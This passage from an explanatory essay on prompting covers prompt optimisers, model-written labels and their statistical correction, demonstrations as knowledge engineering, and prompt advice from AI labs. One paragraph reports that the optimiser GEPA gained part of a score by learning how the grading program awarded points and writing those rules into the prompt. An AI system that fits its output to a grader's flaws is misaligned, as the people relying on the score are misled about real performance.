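More recent results are mixed. *PrefPO* (2026) compared its optimiser with others on nine tasks. PrefPO led on four, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two, so the winning prompt still included demonstrations on a third of the tasks. *MoPrO-SD* (2026) added retrieved demonstrations to already optimised instructions for detecting an author's stance. The demonstrations helped some of the five models on some datasets, and three per class were not consistently better than one.

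For reasoning models, much of the remaining gain seems to come from changing how answers are written. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent on 500 mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from rules such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned answers that almost matched into exact matches. On mixed reasoning tasks with small Qwen3 models, *p1* (2026) found that GEPA scored close to the original prompt.

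*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested four kinds of optimiser on Qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, and found no significant gain from any of them. Most of the experiments had only 5 development, 8 validation and 20 test items, too few to reveal a modest improvement. The result on graduate-level science questions is more convincing because it rests on 190 items. Five versions of the prompt scored between 85.3 and 86.8 per cent, and in 28 rounds GEPA never produced a rewrite good enough to keep. Yang and Li conclude that a better prompt can fix misunderstood instructions and formats but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

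Their one large gain came on a financial analysis task with GPT-6. They report it as 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the two scores they give, 0.704 and 0.891, differ by 0.19. They estimate that a quarter of the 0.14 came from GEPA working out how the grading program awarded points and writing those rules into the prompt. A bank that used GEPA with a flawed metric would get a prompt fitted to the metric's flaws.

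Optimising a prompt can also lower its score. When Yang and Li started a search from a set of preset rules for the model, the score on the financial task fell from 0.67 to about 0.13 in three of five runs. They recommend keeping the original prompt unless the optimised one does better on held-out items, which requires labels that the search has not used.

As with orderings and formats, a prompt optimised for one model may not suit another. Agrawal and colleagues found that instructions GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt that GEPA had tuned for DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than a hand-written one on two tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on one with GLM 5. The scores in that paper are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each test had 36 questions and that one answer moved a score by nearly three points.

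### Models as annotators

If human annotators are too expensive, a team can prompt a model to write the labels. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers, who are paid per item through online platforms, at annotating text. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites several studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers on fairly objective tasks such as finding names in text.

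Accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions if errors are more common in one group than another. Suppose a bank wants to know whether customers who write by email report late cards more often than those who use its app. It has 10,000 messages from each group, and the true share is 20 per cent in both. The model misses one in ten of these reports in the app and three in ten in emails, where they tend to be buried in longer text, and makes no other mistakes. Its labels are 96 per cent accurate overall, but the estimated share is 18 per cent for the app and 14 per cent for email. That difference is nearly eight standard errors, so any standard test would find it statistically significant. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of systematic error from random error, which mostly makes real relationships look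 weaker.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such mistakes happen in social science. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, had 18 models label them with several prompts each, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

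GPT-4o found a significant difference in 26.3 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, it missed 31.7 per cent and got the direction wrong in 4.3 per cent. Giving the two kinds of case equal weight, the error rate is

(26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 = 31.2 per cent.

The smallest models were wrong about half the time, barely better than randomly assigned labels, which were wrong 52.6 per cent of the time. When the seven best models found a real difference, they seldom got its size right. Even for GPT-4o, only 2.7 per cent of the estimates were within 10 per cent of the size found with human labels.

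High label accuracy helped less than one might expect. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 96 per cent led to the wrong verdict 16 per cent of the time. Including demonstrations in the prompt made little difference, but only 21 of the 199 prompts had any, so the study is weak evidence of what carefully chosen demonstrations could do.

Some of these disagreements are not really due to the models, because a result near the significance threshold can also change from significant to not significant between two samples labelled by people. Error rates were highest near the threshold, at close to 70 per cent for false positives. However, Baumann and colleagues dropped items on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier for the models. The models tested are also well behind the current best.

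A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only one can also get a false result, on purpose or by accident. In 94.4 per cent of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

### Correcting the model's labels with a small sample

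Researchers can keep the model's labels if they also have people label a small random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this, which works without any assumption about how the model makes its predictions. For an average, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

The first term is the average of the model's labels f(x) over all N unlabelled items. The second is the average difference between the human label y and the model's label on the n items that people have checked. It measures the model's bias and removes it.

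Suppose the bank wants to know what share of its 100,000 messages report a late card, and the model's estimate is 24 per cent. Staff then label 500 messages picked at random and find 100 reports of late cards. The model flags 118 of the same messages, because it misses 4 real reports and adds 22 false ones. The correction is (100 − 118)/500, or −3.6 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 20.4 per cent.

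| | Estimate (%) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 24.0 | 0.1 | 23.7 to 24.3 |
| 500 human labels only | 20.0 | 1.8 | 16.5 to 23.5 |
| Model's labels, corrected | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.4 to 22.4 |

The model's labels alone give a very narrow interval, but it is probably centred on the wrong number. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 1,550 human labels, so staff have about 1,050 fewer messages to label. The standard error depends on how often the model and the staff disagree, and here they disagreed on 26 of the 500 messages (5.2 per cent). If they disagreed on 30 per cent, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the 500 human labels alone.

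*PPI++* (2023) fixes that problem by weighting the model's labels by λ in both terms of the formula. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. The method chooses λ from the data. In the bank's case, the best value is about 0.8, which lowers the standard error from 1.02 to 0.94 points. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

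The correction is valid only if the bank knows how likely each message was to be sampled. If staff label only messages that look odd or that the model is unsure of, the sample exaggerates the model's errors. The selective annotation methods described earlier, which pick informative items, are therefore unsuitable here unless the analysis adjusts for the unequal chances of being sampled. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) recommends sampling separately within each group the study compares, so that each has enough human labels to detect differences in error rates between groups.

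Having several models vote is a poor substitute for the human sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that different models often make highly correlated errors, so they can agree on a wrong label. A cheaper improvement is to keep the model's probability for each label instead of only its top choice. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that this can make a material difference to the precision of the corrected results.

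Correction can make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues tested two related methods, and both reduced false positives to the intended level but increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. This is probably because corrected estimates are less precise. If the bank compares two groups with 500 human labels each, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the bank will usually miss a real difference of two points. With uncorrected labels, it would detect that difference but would also report many that do not exist. With only 100 human labels and no model, Baumann and colleagues got false positives in about 10 per cent of cases, against 30 to 40 per cent when they filled in the remaining items with uncorrected model labels.

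The 500 messages are a random sample of those the bank actually receives, so they can also serve as a test set. Their labels can both correct the estimate and measure the prompt's accuracy. The bank must not use them to choose the prompt, because a prompt chosen that way will tend to make fewer errors on them than on the other 99,500, and the correction will be too small.

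## Writing demonstrations as knowledge engineering

A bank can have a model label its messages and an optimiser write its prompt, but the bank still has to decide which messages belong under card_arrival and which under card_delivery_estimate. The people who run its card service know the difference, often without having put it into words. Knowledge engineers drew this kind of knowledge out of experts and encoded it in expert systems. Writing demonstrations for a prompt involves much of the same work.

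### Knowledge engineering in ordinary language

Allen, Stork and Groth describe two ways in which language models could change knowledge engineering. In the first, engineers use the models as tools to draft questions for experts, turn text into formal facts or generate test data. The finished system may also contain language models, but it combines them with formal knowledge, such as rules or a knowledge graph (a network of facts like "Lisbon, capital of, Portugal"). In the second, the expert's knowledge goes into a prompt in ordinary language, and the language model does the job of the inference engine.

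A prompt with demonstrations belongs to the second scenario. Its main attraction is that nobody has to translate the expert's knowledge into a formal notation, so experts with no training in such notation could write and correct the prompt themselves. Allen and colleagues add the condition that the model's inferences must be predictable enough for the task. In 2023 they saw the models' tendency to invent facts as an obstacle.

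Their account of the field also contains an objection to calling this knowledge engineering at all. They describe the craft as turning knowledge from natural language into formal language, and the second scenario leaves that step out. Citing the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, they explain that the step matters because people reason with less bias from their existing beliefs when they replace words with symbols and manipulate the symbols by fixed rules. PUFF's engine could use the word "emphysema" only as its rules allowed, whereas a language model processes the word using everything it has learned about it. Mishra and colleagues showed how this can go wrong when they moved definitions to different labels and Mistral 7B mostly kept to the old meanings.

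A bank could recover some of the benefit by giving its intents arbitrary codes, such as C1 and C2. Pan and colleagues found that, from 16 demonstrations, the largest models learned arbitrary labels as well as they learned ordinary ones, but small models did not.

Writing demonstrations counts as knowledge engineering only under a broader definition, and only if the team elicits the knowledge, puts it into a usable form, tests it and maintains it. Many teams don't meet these conditions because they stop after writing the prompt.

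### What knowledge engineers found when they tried prompting

In *Knowledge Prompting*, Koutsiana, Walker and colleagues (2024) studied a four-day hackathon with 39 participants in August 2023. Seven groups used language models for tasks such as extracting facts from text and designing ontologies, which formally define the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. Two researchers observed the 30 participants who consented, and 14 volunteers gave interviews afterwards.

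Participants had trouble finding a suitable dataset, writing prompts and judging the output. One said that after the group had settled on a prompt, the trickiest part was getting consistent responses, especially when a script ran the prompt thousands of times. Another worried about getting output "that you cannot reproduce one hour later". Judging the output was mostly manual work. A program can compare extracted facts with a reference list, but ontologies often have no such reference, so an expert has to read them. The models also added facts that nobody had asked for, which someone then had to check. Given a sentence saying that someone was born in a certain country, for example, a model might add that the country belongs to the European Union.

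The interviewees disagreed about whether prompting is a skill. Some thought any developer could do it by trial and error. Others said experience helped, and one thought the models did especially well with a few examples. Several who could not design ontologies called that skill important, especially for judging the models' output, because without it they found it hard to tell what good output would look like. This gives some support to the comparison with traditional knowledge engineering, which requires the same skill.

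The study is less informative about demonstrations. The participants were mostly building knowledge graphs, which is Allen and colleagues' first scenario, and 31 of the 39 were PhD students. They had about three days and used models available in 2023.

### Eliciting a distinction

Suppose someone at the bank interviews the head of card support, who explains that the card_arrival intent is for cards already on their way and card_delivery_estimate is for questions about how long delivery takes. The interviewer then reads out a message that fits both descriptions: "I ordered my card on Monday. How long does delivery take?"

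The head of support thinks about what the staff would do. They would reply with the usual delivery time, and they trace a card only when a customer thinks something has gone wrong. So the first explanation was incomplete, and the rule becomes:

- Use card_arrival when the customer thinks a card they ordered is late or lost.
- Use card_delivery_estimate when the customer only wants to know how long delivery takes, even if they have already ordered.

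The interviewer asks for cases near the boundary, with a reason for each.

| Message | Intent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I ordered my card on Monday. How long does delivery take? | card_delivery_estimate | The card is on its way, but nothing has gone wrong. |
| It's been two weeks. How long does delivery take? | card_arrival | This is worded as a question about delivery times, but the customer is reporting a late card. |
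| My card isn't here yet, but I only ordered it yesterday. When will it come? | card_delivery_estimate | The customer doesn't think it is late. |
| Where is my card? | card_arrival | Someone who asks this expected to have it by now. |

PUFF's engineers worked in much the same way when they took a physiologist through 100 cases and found gaps in what the physiologist had told them. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls such gaps "unknowns", meaning the difference between what the prompt and other instructions contain and what the work requires. When the model meets one, it has to guess what the user wants. Here it would have had to guess which of two overlapping descriptions takes priority.

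### Rules, examples or both

The rule covers messages that nobody foresaw, but its effect depends on how the model interprets "thinks a card is late". The examples show how to interpret that phrase, but several rules would fit them. From the first two messages alone, a model could conclude that any mention of weeks means card_arrival. Including the rule with the examples excludes that reading.

The evidence for using both instructions and demonstrations is favourable but indirect. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that prompts with both usually scored highest. Mishra and colleagues, who used real coding guidelines, found that demonstrations could redirect a model that had largely ignored a changed definition, but that adding randomly chosen correct examples lowered performance. Neither result shows what happens when an expert picks cases to illustrate a rule, because the first study used an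 optimiser to choose demonstrations and the harmful ones in the second were random. Qiu and colleagues found that small models given only unusual examples, in this case negated film reviews, got worse at ordinary ones, which is a reason not to use boundary cases alone.

Model developers recommend using both instructions and demonstrations. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, suggests a prompt with sections for the model's role, instructions, examples and further context, usually in that order. One sample prompt sorts product reviews into positive, negative and neutral, but its instructions don't define these labels. The only guidance on what counts as neutral is a demonstration, "Battery life is okay, but the ear pads feel cheap", which many people would call mildly negative. That one example moves the boundary between neutral and negative, and someone who read only the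 instructions would not notice.

Software can now do part of what demonstrations used to do. For classification, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving the model a field that accepts only the valid labels, or using structured outputs, a feature that keeps answers in a fixed layout. The format and the list of labels then no longer depend on the examples. That leaves the bank with the part that needs an expert, which is the meaning of each label and the boundaries between them.

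The bank also has to decide whether to put the expert's reasons in the prompt. If each demonstration gives a reason before the label, the model will probably do the same, and staff can then read a reason for each intent it chooses. But the answers get longer, and the stated reason may not be what determined the label. Allen and colleagues list as an open question whether an explanation that justifies an answer, without necessarily showing how the model reached it, is good enough for a knowledge system.

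### Testing a distinction

Overall accuracy will rarely show whether the interview was worth the effort. Suppose the two card intents make up 3 per cent of the bank's messages and the old prompt gets a fifth of those wrong. If the new rule and examples halve the errors, overall accuracy rises by 0.3 points. With 900 random test messages and accuracy near 90 per cent, the standard error is one point, too large for the test to reliably detect that improvement. About 27 of the 900 messages would have one of these intents, and on 27 messages a fall in the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent is only about one standard error, if the two prompts' errors are unrelated. On 200 messages with these intents, the same fall is nearly three standard errors.

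The bank therefore needs a separate test set for the distinction between the two intents. It cannot reuse the four boundary cases, because the prompt contains their answers. It also should not take only messages that the old prompt assigned to one of the two intents, because that would leave out messages the prompt wrongly assigned to other intents. The bank still needs the random test set to check that the new examples have not made classification of the other 75 intents less accurate.

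As an easier first check, Anthropic suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task and asking them to follow it. If the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. Annotation projects run a similar check by having two people label a trial batch from the written guidelines. The bank could do the same with two members of staff and calculate their kappa. If they can't agree on card_arrival after reading the rule, more demonstrations are unlikely to help.

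### Maintaining the examples

Suppose the bank later adds an intent called card_tracking, for customers who ask where a card is but don't think it is late. "Where is my card?" might now belong there. Someone has to change the rule, then find and correct every demonstration and test label the change affects. If they change only the rule, it will conflict with the old demonstrations. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that a model with about 7 billion weights would keep following the demonstrations.

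Maintaining demonstrations still takes much less work than maintaining a training set. Banking77 has about 130 training messages per intent, so a team that fine-tunes a model has to reread about 260 messages and train again when it moves the boundary between two intents. A team that uses a prompt may have to reread only ten demonstrations. But if it retrieves demonstrations from a labelled pool, it has to maintain that pool like a training set.

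To do any of this, the team has to know where each demonstration came from. It would help to record the source of the message, who decided on the label, when and why, and which rule the message illustrates. Koutsiana and colleagues propose similar records for knowledge graphs, called "KG cards", which cover provenance, construction, the knowledge included, completeness, safety and licensing. In 2023, Allen and colleagues listed managing collections of prompts as an open question.

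The usual advice now is to treat prompts as software. OpenAI advises developers to keep them in the application's code, where colleagues review each change, and to add representative test cases before altering a prompt in use. It also offered a service for storing reusable prompts on its own servers, but scheduled the service to close on 30 November 2026, so teams that relied on it had to move their prompts.

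Teams now have little financial reason to remove old demonstrations. According to *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026), a news report, cached input tokens cost up to 95 per cent less than uncached ones. Outdated examples can therefore stay in a prompt for years without anyone noticing their cost.

### Advice from the laboratories in 2026

Much of the newest advice is about agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor. Teams write reusable instruction files for them. A file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md gives general information about a project, and skill files describe how to do particular jobs. The agent opens a skill only when it needs it, much as a retriever adds only the demonstrations relevant to the current query.

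These files grew as people added a rule for each mistake, and the developers now recommend cutting them back. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80 per cent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic staff who read records of their own use of Claude Code had found requests in which the standing instructions, the skills and the user's words conflicted.

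Anthropic used to give its models examples of how to use each tool, but it found that the examples limit the newest models to the kinds of action shown. It now prefers to make tools self-explanatory. For instance, a to-do list tool lets the model mark a task only as pending, in progress or completed, which suggests how to use it.

Anthropic's general guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of an answer, but the two pieces of advice concern different kinds of work. An agent fixing a program has many good ways to proceed, and a few examples may steer it away from the others. A model sorting bank messages should choose one of 77 labels and draw the boundaries between them where the bank does, so the examples are meant to narrow its choices.

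An instruction that relies on examples replaced one of the deleted rules. Claude Code's instructions used to tell the model to write no comments by default. They now tell it to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. The team's existing code serves as a set of demonstrations that nobody has to write or update separately.

Anthropic's advice on the number of examples has also changed. Its earlier page, *Multishot prompting*, recommended three to five examples, with more for better performance. Its current guide recommends a few well-made examples that are close to the real use and varied enough to cover unusual cases. For worked examples in prompts to models that reason before answering, the guide recommends giving the problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, but Anthropic gives no measurements for this advice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reasoning models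 did better with short notes on technique than with full worked solutions, so a brief statement of the method is probably safer.

The information worth keeping in the files is close to what a knowledge engineer would have looked for. Anthropic recommends filling CLAUDE.md mainly with a project's hidden pitfalls and leaving out anything the model could find on its own. It finds skills most useful when they contain opinions, knowledge or practices specific to a team or product.

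### Caulfield's model library

In November 2026, Mike Caulfield, who develops methods for checking claims online, published a prompt that relies on examples of reasoning. Caulfield (2026), in *The "Model Library" Approach to Prompting*, starts from a framework for judging a piece of evidence, such as a photo shared on social media. It has four questions:

1. What do people think the item is, and what do they think it shows?
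2. What is it really, who made it and why?
3. Given the full context, does it show what people think it shows?
4. How does it fit with everything else known about the issue?

One of Caulfield's cases is a photo of Usha Vance without her wedding ring, posted with the suggestion that her marriage to the US vice president was in trouble. The photo is genuine, but it comes from an event the couple attended together. She had already explained that she often leaves the ring off, and the other evidence suggests the marriage is continuing as usual.

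Caulfield expects poor results from a prompt that lists the four questions and tells the model to answer each, because models follow such lists mechanically. A model told to end with the broader evidence for or against a claim will often present two sides even when the evidence is lopsided. The list also doesn't suit every item. For example, the third question may not matter if a photo is entirely AI-generated. In *The "Model Library" Approach to Prompting*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) says the solution is to give the model examples of the reasoning it should do instead of instructions.

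In Allen and colleagues' terms, Caulfield is both the expert and the knowledge engineer, and no one had to formalise ten years of work on the method before a model could apply it. Caulfield judges that models find the context of a photo well about nine times out of ten, and that the hard part is getting a thorough and well-built answer every time. Because this aim differs from solving harder problems, the poor results for worked solutions in mathematics may not apply. The evidence is one practitioner's experience, with no measured comparison between the library and the list of questions.

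### Case-based reasoning

Case-based reasoning, which stores solved cases instead of rules, was already an established alternative in the 1980s. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza summarised the method in 1994 as a cycle of four steps. The program retrieves the stored case most like the new problem, reuses its solution, revises the solution if it fails, and retains the corrected case.

A bank that retrieves demonstrations for each message carries out the first two steps. If staff correct the model's mistakes and add the corrected messages to the candidate pool, the bank carries out the other two as well, and the model can use the corrections on the next similar message without retraining. Like a library of cases, the pool needs pruning, or the bank will keep retrieving old decisions after its policy has changed.

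The main difference is how the old solution becomes a new one. In a case-based system, the designer usually has to program the adaptation, which is hard except for simple problems. A language model adapts the solution without such a program, and this can improve accuracy considerably. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on factual questions, GPT-3 with the nearest stored questions in its prompt was right far more often than a program that just copied the answer to the nearest question.

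The drawback is that the adaptation is hidden. A program that copies a stored solution can display the case it used. With a language model, staff can see which demonstrations were in the prompt but not which of them determined the answer. They can find out roughly by removing the demonstrations one at a time and rerunning the model.

### What examples leave unstated

Expert systems have an advantage over demonstrations because their rules are explicit. A lung specialist could read PUFF's 55 rules and object to the one about emphysema. A set of 20 labelled messages contains no explicit rule, and two people who study it may infer different ones. Writing the rule and the reasons beside the examples, as the head of card support did, lets colleagues dispute them, but only testing can show whether the model follows the rule.

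Examples can also carry patterns that their author did not intend, which is why Anthropic asks for variety. In the bank's table, the only message that mentions weeks is labelled card_arrival, and the only one that mentions a weekday is labelled card_delivery_estimate. To break these patterns, the bank could add "I ordered my card last Monday and it should have been here by Friday" under card_arrival, and "I'm moving in two weeks. Would a card reach me before then?" under card_delivery_estimate. In older systems, an unintended pattern had to appear in a rule that someone could find, but here the author has to anticipate it or wait for it to show up as an error.

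Examples also offer no guarantees, but neither do instructions in ordinary language, so this objection applies to any use of a language model. Anthropic's advice on agents that handle payments includes a paragraph telling the model not to send money itself. Anthropic adds that this paragraph guides the model but enforces nothing, and recommends that a person approve every use of a tool that can move money. Similarly, if a message reporting a stolen card must always reach a person, the bank should not rely on the model to label it correctly. An IF–THEN rule is still better for this narrow purpose. A separate program could forward every message that contains certain words, though it would also raise some false alarms.

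### Moving to a new model

An expert system's rules meant the same thing on a new computer, but a prompt may not work the same way with a new model. Developers' guides contain many examples. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, because instructions that kept earlier models on track can make answers mechanical. Anthropic tells users of Claude Opus 5 to delete requests to check its work, because the model already does so and the requests make it check too much. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model writes more concisely by default, so the company suggests reviewing prompts that ask it to be concise.

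A new model may also start to obey a rule that the old one ignored. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra全量开放！*, a Chinese news article on the release of GPT-6 Astra, gives the example of an instruction that all plans need approval. An earlier model might have gone ahead without approval, while Astra stops and asks who should approve the plan. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers check every skill file the model can open.

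Demonstrations may be no more portable than the instructions in these cases, since Lu and colleagues found that an order of demonstrations that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. OpenAI recommends tying an application to a dated version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. That postpones the problem, because developers eventually retire old versions, as Anthropic has already done with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms.

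The bank can limit the damage by storing its labelled cases, reasons and rule separately from the prompt. These describe the bank's own decisions and remain correct whichever model it uses. The selection, number, order and layout of the cases in the prompt suit one model and may have to change with the next. PUFF's builders benefited from a similar separation when they reused MYCIN's inference engine with new rules about lungs, whereas the bank keeps the knowledge and replaces the model. Each time it does so, it has to rebuild the prompt from the stored cases and run both test sets again. If it saved only the finished prompt, it would have to go back to the head of card support and ask what the examples were for.
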